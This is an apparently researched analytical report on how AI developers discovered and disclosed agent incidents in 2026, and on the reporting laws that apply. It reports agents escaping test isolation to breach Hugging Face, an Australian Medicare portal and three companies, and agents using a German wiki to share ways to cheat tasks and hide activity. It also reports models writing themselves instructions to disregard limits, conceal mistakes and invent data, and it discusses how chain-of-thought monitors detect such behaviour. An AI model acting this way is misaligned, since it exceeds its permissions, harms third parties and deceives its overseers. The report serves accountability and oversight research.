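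Security companies disagreed about the value of such access in October, when Anthropic was giving METR researchers employee-level access to assess risks more generally. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the oversight that people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the step but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that a small group will find real problems only in the areas it has time to reach.

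Krell's objection is especially strong for the transcripts. Six people working full-time for eight weeks have 1,920 hours, enough to read about 115,000 transcripts at one minute each. That is just over 1% of the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan flagged. METR would have to rely on samples and on software, possibly including Anthropic's own.

METR could avoid part of this problem by testing Anthropic's search instead of repeating it. It could write a hundred realistic transcripts of break-ins, hide them among the real ones and count how many the search finds. If the search found 95 of them, its failure to find a fifth incident would be much stronger evidence that there wasn't one than it is now.

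## OpenAI and Google in 2026: what they knew before outsiders published

Anthropic could at least claim that no outsider had reported its four break-ins before it found them. In September 2026, OpenAI and Google each confirmed an incident only after journalists had reported it, though each had apparently known about it for weeks. A company in this position can still say it found the problem first, but that would also confirm that it kept quiet about it.

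### A message board on a German wiki

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous AI agents took over DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. According to a Reuters report of 4 September, which NDTV carried, they made more than 15,000 edits and used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, avoid OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

A group of researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. Gizmodo names them as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They suspected OpenAI because about half the agents used names that suggested a link with the company and much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own, so the main question left is when it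 found out.

| DseWiki | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used the site | From May 2026, for roughly two months | The edits themselves |
| OpenAI learned of it | Weeks before 4 September | Two unnamed sources |
| OpenAI acted | Unclear, but it had sent the European Commission a report by 7 September | The Commission's confirmation |
| Outsiders found it | The site's moderator was deleting pages in June; the researchers found the edits in late August | The edits and the researchers' account |
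| The public learned of it | 4 September from Reuters; 5 September from OpenAI | Published statements |

The first outsider to notice was probably the moderator, who was already deleting the agents' pages in June but may not have known where they came from. Unless OpenAI knew about the problem by then, it cannot claim to have found it first, even if it found it before the researchers did.

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, describes the sources as employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet. The Reuters text that NDTV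 carried calls them only people familiar with the matter, so the weaker description is safer.

Some evidence does not depend on these sources. The researchers said they had seen OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly after the episode. If they identified the visitors correctly, somebody at OpenAI knew about the site, though the published account does not date the visits. The report to the European Commission could be better evidence, because OpenAI wrote it and the Commission holds it. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, that would prove OpenAI knew before Reuters published. It would also help OpenAI by showing that it had told at least one regulator without waiting for the press.

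### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI first said that it could not respond meaningfully to the report because Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it. That is a fair answer to detailed findings about thousands of edits, but OpenAI did not need the report to say when its own staff had first heard of DseWiki. It had also analysed some of the material the day before publication, when it disputed an outside expert's view that the agents had tried to hack the site.

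OpenAI also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it. This explains why the report OpenAI published on 26 August omitted the wiki, but not why OpenAI had not disclosed it elsewhere.

OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation "of the incident". Reuters' sources had described resistance to a wider investigation, so both statements could be literally true. Emails from the time might settle the question, but nobody has published any.

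The spokesperson added that OpenAI had disclosed relevant incidents. By then, OpenAI's security team had known for more than three weeks that an agent had broken into an Australian government website, but the company had not yet told the government. OpenAI might not have considered that incident relevant to a question about a German wiki, but anyone who took the statement as a general assurance would have been wrong.

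OpenAI's tone changed a day later, on 5 September. According to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, the company said that its disclosure practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

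SiliconANGLE reports OpenAI's explanation for treating the two cases differently. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach through the usual process for security incidents. It saw the wiki as another instance of misalignment, its term for models departing from their intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI had already described such behaviour in research on its coding agents and in safety notes for GPT-5.6.

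This is a form of the prior-finding defence, applied to a type of behaviour. It has some force, because OpenAI had not hidden that its models sometimes misbehave this way. But the safety notes for GPT-5.6 did not help the moderator, who needed to know who was writing on the site and how to stop them. Outsiders also could not challenge OpenAI's classification of the incident while they did not know about it, as with Boeing's undisclosed assessment of its cockpit alert.

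OpenAI had an earlier opportunity to disclose the wiki. Nolan reports that Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to the company after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer.

### Hugging Face noticed first

OpenAI cannot defend itself by citing an earlier internal finding of the Hugging Face breach itself, because Hugging Face detected it first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supplies most of the dates.

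| Hugging Face | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs inside OpenAI | Late May 2026 | OpenAI's account |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | From 11 July | OpenAI's account |
| Outsiders found it | By 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the activity | Hugging Face's disclosure |
| OpenAI learned of it | 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual activity; 20 July, when staff made the connection to Hugging Face | OpenAI's account |
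| OpenAI acted | 19 July, when it began stopping test runs | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI disclosed its part | 21 July | OpenAI's statement |

The breach happened during internal tests of how well models can attack software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most tests, isolated from each other. The agents found ways around both restrictions, shared what they learned, and eventually attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test.

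OpenAI had an earlier internal finding about the cause. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Its staff removed exposed passwords, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, then restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

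The people in charge of the July repair did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They treated the outage as a fault in one service, and deleted the message board only as a side effect of rebuilding that service. OpenAI had known since May what they needed to know, but the finding did not help because it never reached them. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

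OpenAI behaved well in other respects. It disclosed its part two days after its own alert, and its later account includes the unflattering dates from May. Without that account, outsiders would have had little chance of learning about the May warning. OpenAI also worked with the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

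### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring uses AI to read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had such monitors before the breach but did not run them on these tests.

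The claim is plausible. In the reasoning that OpenAI has published, some agents wrote openly that they were attacking a real company, possibly without permission, and a competent monitor should detect that. But OpenAI also says it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the types of behaviour in this incident. One would expect a monitor improved in this way to detect the incident, so its success is weak evidence that it would detect a different one.

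The NRC faces a similar difficulty when it asks whether a licensee would have found a problem anyway. OpenAI's claim is easier to test, because somebody can replay the July transcripts in order and record when the monitor first raises an alert. A fair test would use two versions of the monitor. The version from before the breach would show whether OpenAI's only mistake was not switching it on. The improved version should be tested on incidents that nobody used to improve it. DseWiki and the Australian break-in would be good candidates if OpenAI did not use them for that. METR or another outside group should choose the transcripts and run the test.

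OpenAI's statement that its monitors were very effective at flagging the July activity is incomplete without a false alarm rate. Its later search of old records covered billions of runs. In a billion harmless runs, a monitor that wrongly flags one in a million would raise 1,000 false alarms, which would take 500 hours to check at half an hour each. A monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise a million, and staff would soon stop reading them.

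An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the breach, a much longer lead than the monitor's extra day, but the tests continued. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Records of real alerts since August, including how long each took to resolve, would show whether staff follow the rule when a pause would delay important work.

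Even if the monitor works very well on the model that attacked Hugging Face, it might work much worse on that model's successor. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

If OpenAI's claim holds up, it is evidence that the company's corrective action works, but it does not improve the company's record in July, when the monitors were not running on the tests that needed them.

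### The Medicare portal: found first, reported late

OpenAI has a much better claim to have found the Australian incident first. On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

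No outsider appears to have noticed the break-in. OpenAI discovered it while searching old runs after the Hugging Face breach. The dates come mainly from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out these messages.

| Medicare portal | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent broke in | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) | Released documents |
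| OpenAI learned of it | By 12 August | OpenAI's internal record, as the documents describe it |
| OpenAI told the government agency | 10 September | Its email |
| Outsiders found it | 11 September, when the agency's staff read the email | Released documents |
| The agency took the portal offline | 15 September | Released documents |
| The public learned of it | Late September, from the Australian prime minister | His announcement |

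OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the break-in to tell the government. The EPA's Audit Policy gives companies 21 days to report a violation, and the FAA gives airlines one day. While OpenAI waited, the portal stayed online with a flaw that OpenAI knew about but the government did not, and another attacker could have used it.

The way OpenAI sent the warning added to the delay. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours. The email said that an OpenAI model had got into the server, but the agency initially rated the impact as low. A phone call to somebody senior would probably have worked better.

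The Australian government was also slow. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the email until nine days later. On 18 September, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so OpenAI may deserve less blame for the public's wait after that date than for the four weeks before its email.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests that staff had been waiting until they understood the incident better. The FAA's rule addresses the temptation to wait by requiring a quick notice first and a full report later. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August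 that an agent had got into the portal, and sent the details when it had them.

OpenAI was not ignorant in this case. It searched and found an intrusion that the victim had missed, which is good evidence that the search was worth doing. The accusation that OpenAI delayed is much harder to answer, because the evidence comes from its own record of 12 August.

### When Google knew

Google's incident involved Irregular, the contractor whose test environments had also let Anthropic's models reach the internet. In May 2026, Irregular was testing Google's Gemini model on a fictional company when the model reached the open internet and got into the systems of three real companies. In at least some of the cases, it guessed login details. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers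 guessing login credentials during test*.

| Google | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini entered three systems | May 2026 | Google's confirmation |
| Google learned of it | July, by the end of the month at the latest | Google and Irregular |
| Google acted | Opened an investigation in July; told the three companies on an unpublished date | Google's statements |
| Outsiders found it | Irregular by late July; journalists by 18 September | Irregular and press reports |
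| The public learned of it | 18 September | Press reports and Google's confirmation |

Google said that it detected the incidents in July, but Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of that month. Google's staff may have noticed the incidents before Irregular told them, or Google may have used "detected" for what it did afterward. An internal record dated before Irregular's notice would show that the staff noticed first. Without one, Google can claim to have known before the journalists, but there is little reason to think its own monitoring found the incidents.

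Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular said the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. OpenAI (2026) says in its August post on outside cyber tests that it was notified on 29 July. It published an account six days later, on 4 August. If Google heard at about the same time, it stayed publicly silent for about seven weeks.

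The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's model exploited a real website and used login details it found there, while Google says that Gemini stopped on its own in all three cases. Google said it did not publish because this showed that the safety mechanisms had worked in the end, so the behaviour was not misalignment and did not require public disclosure. It also told the affected companies, which is the most urgent duty. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that Google had worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests.

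News accounts differ on how far Gemini went. Qazinform says it stopped before completing the action, while Eastern Eye says it stopped after realising it had accessed real companies. If Eastern Eye is right, Gemini entered strangers' systems even though it later stopped. Google could clear this up by publishing the sequence of events for each case.

Anthropic's internal model gives another reason for doubt. It also stopped by itself, but it usually carried on when staff reran it. Three stops out of three is better evidence than one, but a model that stops only half the time would still stop three times in a row one time in eight. If Google has rerun its transcripts, the results would be worth publishing, because Google's reason for staying silent depends on them.

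Constantin argues that the four companies' incidents were largely one problem at one supplier, and so are better evidence about managing suppliers than about what the models can do. That is a good reason not to count them as four independent escapes, but it doesn't justify silence, because an early warning from one company can help the others that use the same faulty test environment. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes Google as one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

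### OpenAI's reporting process

On 16 September, eleven days after admitting that its practices had to expand, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of earlier misbehaviour. The company conceded that its disclosures had been ad hoc. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, it had often waited until it could combine several cases into one report or add them to a new model's system card.

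Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, says that all six cases involved unreleased models or training runs:

- A model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, some of which told it to disregard its limits.
- A model in training wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model used somebody else's exposed access key, then made up the figures it had failed to find.
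- Models uploaded files to public sites so that they could cite them.
- Models passed messages between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.
- Agents working together shared a file through public sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

OpenAI warned that these were individual cases and did not show how often its models misbehave. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so OpenAI published those cases 38 to 114 days after discovering them. The behaviour was sometimes much older, with one upload dating from October 2025.

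Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. The third track is for larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve third parties. It has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal, security and other disclosure obligations can delay the details.

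The deadlines would have made a real difference to the six cases, but they might have made none to the incidents that outsiders exposed. If OpenAI had learned about DseWiki on 10 August (a date invented for this example), the twelve-day track would have required it to publish by 26 August, more than a week before Reuters did. But DseWiki belonged to someone else, so OpenAI could have put the case on the track with no deadline. OpenAI has said it would have put the Hugging Face breach on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

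Disclosure can reasonably take longer when somebody else is affected, because the victim should hear first and may need time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. But outsiders are also most likely to discover these cases, because the evidence is on the victim's computer. OpenAI could keep the flexible timetable for the full report but set a short deadline for telling the victim and a later one for a brief public notice.

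OpenAI's own employees make all the decisions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that senior safety and alignment leaders determine whether a case needs further investigation, and ITPro says that technical staff decide whether to publish it. An employee they overrule can appeal to senior leadership. An appeal would help if a middle manager wanted to bury an awkward case, but much less if the resistance came from executives, as Nolan's account of the wiki alleges.

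News accounts of the process mention no separate route for outsiders to flag a case and no deadline for answering one. An employee who read about DseWiki in the newspaper could presumably flag it, and the accounts mention no rule excluding problems that outsiders have also reported. If OpenAI then published a report, the report should include how the company discovered the behaviour. The six reports also came with discovery dates, which make it easier to check a later claim that OpenAI already knew about a problem, although OpenAI supplies the dates itself.

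### From late September to December

In late September, the independent research group Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried a crude attack on the US Department of Education's website, without success. Mediafax's Romanian news report *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that OpenAI separately confirmed that one of its tools had accessed US federal websites, but said that it had retrieved only public information. Both accounts can be true, because the reported attack failed and OpenAI's statement covers only what its tool retrieved. Transluce also reported unusual activity on other government sites, but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI.

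OpenAI said it had introduced new safeguards more than a month earlier, and that the cases it had identified happened before then. If so, that answers the charge that the problem continues, at least for the cases it has found. Its review was still going on, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the review would go back to November 2025.

By October, OpenAI was also promising faster warnings. Kwon said it would notify affected parties immediately. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was more cautious on 15 October, saying in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that OpenAI contacts an organisation once it is confident it has identified an incident. Since OpenAI judges when it is confident, a slow investigation could still delay the warning, as seems to have happened with Medicare. OpenAI did not commit to a deadline in October, and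 it does not appear to have set a fixed one for these cases by December 2026.

Lehane also said that OpenAI lets organisations affected by its older incidents decide whether it names them. When it doesn't name them, it publishes a general account of what it found and did. An organisation that has just learned of a break-in may well want privacy, and OpenAI should respect that. But if a researcher later finds traces of OpenAI's agents on a hospital's website, and OpenAI replies that an earlier general account covered the incident, nobody outside OpenAI can check that. OpenAI could give a dated list of the affected organisations to an independent body such as METR, which could then confirm whether the hospital was listed before the researcher came forward.

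## AI law: what a developer gains by finding and reporting its own failures

The reporting deadlines OpenAI announced in September 2026 are voluntary, and it can change them. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have made some incident reports compulsory. Under all four sets of rules, a developer's own discovery of an incident can start a deadline, and the developer must still report the incident even if it has fixed the fault. Only one part of the EU's law expressly counts a company's own report in its favour when an authority sets a fine.

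### Incidents and deadlines in three states

The state laws share most of their wording. They apply to companies that train a "frontier" model, one that takes more than 10^26 computing operations, though the main fines are only for those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

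- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

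A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few listed ways the model could do this, such as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or evading its developer's control.

Most of the known incidents of 2026 probably don't meet these definitions. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. DseWiki is a closer case, because the agents there shared ways to hide what they were doing. But OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if the concealment showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did.

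California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a much shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one did. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the 72 hours run from when the developer learns such facts, and it must tell both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Both acts use California's four kinds of incident and its 24-hour rule. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's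 *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and both acts take effect on 1 January 2027.

Whether a reporting deadline runs from discovery or from reasonable belief matters most when evidence builds up slowly. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes California's law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. Suppose staff see strong signs on 1 March that a model has been deceiving its monitors, and confirm it on 20 March. On that reading, California's deadline is 4 April. In New York or Illinois it could be 4 March, more than two weeks before staff are certain. OpenAI says it contacts an affected organisation once it is confident about an incident, which is closer to California's rule.

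None of these deadlines runs from the incident itself, so a developer that never notices an incident has nothing to report. On its own, that would reward developers for not looking for incidents. The states partly correct this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and by allowing fines for not following it. Illinois requires the framework only from 2028. But each developer writes its own framework, and if the wording is vague, it is hard to prove that the developer violated it.

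### No discount for finding it first

These laws penalise a developer for violating their requirements, not for the incident itself. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, makes certain false statements or fails to publish a required document. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In all three states, the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

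None of the three laws provides for a lower fine when a developer finds a failure itself, repairs it promptly or discloses it voluntarily. A developer that finds, fixes and reports an incident on time has complied with the reporting rule, so it owes no fine under that rule. One that finds and fixes the incident but tells nobody has broken the rule, and its own log is evidence of when the reporting period began. An attorney general might treat the repair as making the violation less severe, or decide not to sue, but the company cannot count on either. By contrast, the EPA's Audit Policy sets out in advance what a company must do to get a lower penalty.

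A developer that has already missed its deadline also has little incentive to report the failure. Reporting a month late might reduce the severity of the violation, but no provision guarantees this. A fixed penalty reduction for late but voluntary reports would probably bring the states some reports they would otherwise never receive.

The reports would do little to show who found a problem first. All three states require a report to include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not the date of discovery. A Californian official therefore could not tell from the required details whether a developer had met the 15-day deadline. The reports are also exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

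Outsiders can report incidents too. Unlike the NRC's definition of an allegation, none of the three laws excludes a report because the developer has already logged the problem. Officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review the public's.

Illinois will have a better check from 2028, when each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance with the framework rules and its internal controls. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and could compare a claimed internal finding with the original log. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and take no copies, but must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

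### The EU's two lists of reasons for a fine

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which include the most capable language models. Both sets of rules require companies to report serious incidents. Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act, lists four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment.

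*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did. The provider must report no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

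Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that repairs a fault and reports it a week later may therefore have damaged the evidence an authority needs to check its account. The company could argue that an emergency repair is not part of an investigation, and its position would be stronger if it had kept a copy of the unrepaired version.

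These rules are not yet important in practice. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026, and the main duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act itself sets no deadline in days for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report relevant information about these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Commission has made clear that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise silence, but it does not protect the company from a fine.

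The Act also treats the two groups differently when authorities set fines. Article 99 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) is the general article on penalties and covers high-risk systems. The factors it lists include how the authorities learned of the infringement, in particular whether the company notified them, as well as cooperation and steps to limit the harm.

Under Article 99, a company benefits from having notified the authorities of a failure, and recording it in an internal log does not count as notification. If a company found a fault in March and said nothing until a journalist published in June, it can cite its repair of the fault as mitigation, but it cannot claim to have reported the fault. The article sets no percentage for notification, so the authority decides how much weight to give it.

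Article 101 applies to providers of general-purpose models, and its list of factors is much shorter. The European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with proportionality and appropriateness. It must also consider commitments the company made to the Commission or in a code of practice. The article does not mention how the infringement became known or whether the company reported it.

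An early finding can still help a developer indirectly. Fixing the failure quickly may shorten the infringement, and the Commission could take prompt reporting into account when deciding what fine is proportionate. But the Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and a log showing that the developer knew of the failure but didn't report it could be evidence of intent or negligence.

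The EU's maximum fines are much larger than those in the American states. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Yet the EU states no discount for developers of the most capable models, although a discount could be worth the most there. The omission is odd because the evidence of an incident during internal testing is usually on the developer's own computers, and the Commission has few ways to learn of it unless the developer reports it.

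### What the code of practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its main addition on incidents is a set of reporting deadlines. A company that signs must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware that its model caused it, or is reasonably suspected of having caused it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The longest deadline is 15 days.

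The reports must also contain much more than the American ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis as required contents. The company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the company later claims to have found and fixed the problem before an outsider reported it, the Commission can compare that claim with the timeline already submitted.

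Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report them. The company should therefore already be searching for articles by researchers, even if it thinks it knows about the problem.

### When "we had already fixed it" is false

All three state laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. A false claim of an earlier fix could break either rule, and the attorney general could seek the same fine as for failing to file an incident report. A true statement can also be misleading, for example if a company says it fixed a dangerous fault in May but fixed it in only one of three affected models.

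The prohibition exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that honestly overstated how thoroughly it had searched its records might be exempt if it had good grounds at the time. The prohibition also does not cover many ordinary safety claims, because a false statement about a minor fault may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk or the framework.

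Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This would cover a false repair date in a reply to a Commission information request, but probably not the same date in a press release.

### An employee who reports a logged problem

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer must not retaliate against such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law's transparency and reporting rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses such a danger or violation.

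SB 53 has no exception for problems that the company already knows about. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court rejected such an exception under the state's general whistleblower law, which also protects employees who "disclose" information. A court would probably read "disclose" the same way in SB 53.

A completed repair could weaken the employee's position more than a log entry would. The first ground requires that the company's activities "pose" a danger, and an employee who knows that the fault no longer exists may struggle to meet that requirement. But the second ground covers past violations, so if the company fixed the fault but missed the reporting deadline, the employee can report the missed deadline.

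Large developers in California must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. Those updates could later show whether the company acted before or after the employee's warning. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

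Illinois has nearly the same protections and the same internal process, but SB 315 does not include that rule on proof. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though it leaves rights under other laws intact. The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive, which protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true.

### Found on day 1, published on day 10

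Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and changes the settings of a hospital device, seriously injuring a patient. The developer discovers this and fixes the fault on day 1, so no imminent danger remains. A researcher publishes a report of the incident on day 10. Assume all the laws are in force and apply, and that the developer has signed the EU code but has told no authority.

| Rules | Deadline | Position on day 10 |
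|---|---|---|
| California | Day 16 | Still in time |
| New York | Day 4 | Six days late |
| Illinois | Day 4 | Six days late |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Arguably late |
| EU code of practice | Day 16 for a serious injury | Still in time |

On day 10, the developer could truthfully say that it found and fixed the problem first. If it had not yet reported the problem to the state, it would still have six days to do so in California, but in New York and Illinois it would be admitting that it had missed the deadline.

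Neither the repair nor the researcher's article changes these dates, so the developer does not have to report the failure before outsiders do, whereas it would under the EPA's policy.

A second developer that knew nothing of the incident until it read the researcher's article would be in a better position. If the article contained enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the second developer would have until day 13 to report it in New York and Illinois. The first developer is in breach even though it was more watchful. That result is defensible, because the first developer could have warned other hospitals nine days earlier. But the second developer should also face consequences if its framework promised monitoring that would have caught the incident.

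### Enforcement by December 2026

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in 2026, so neither state could have enforced them that year. California could have enforced its law all year. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

No fine from that period under SB 53 or Article 101 is widely known, but this is weak evidence that officials found nothing wrong. California's incident reports are confidential, and the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. A case opened in August could easily still have been open in December.
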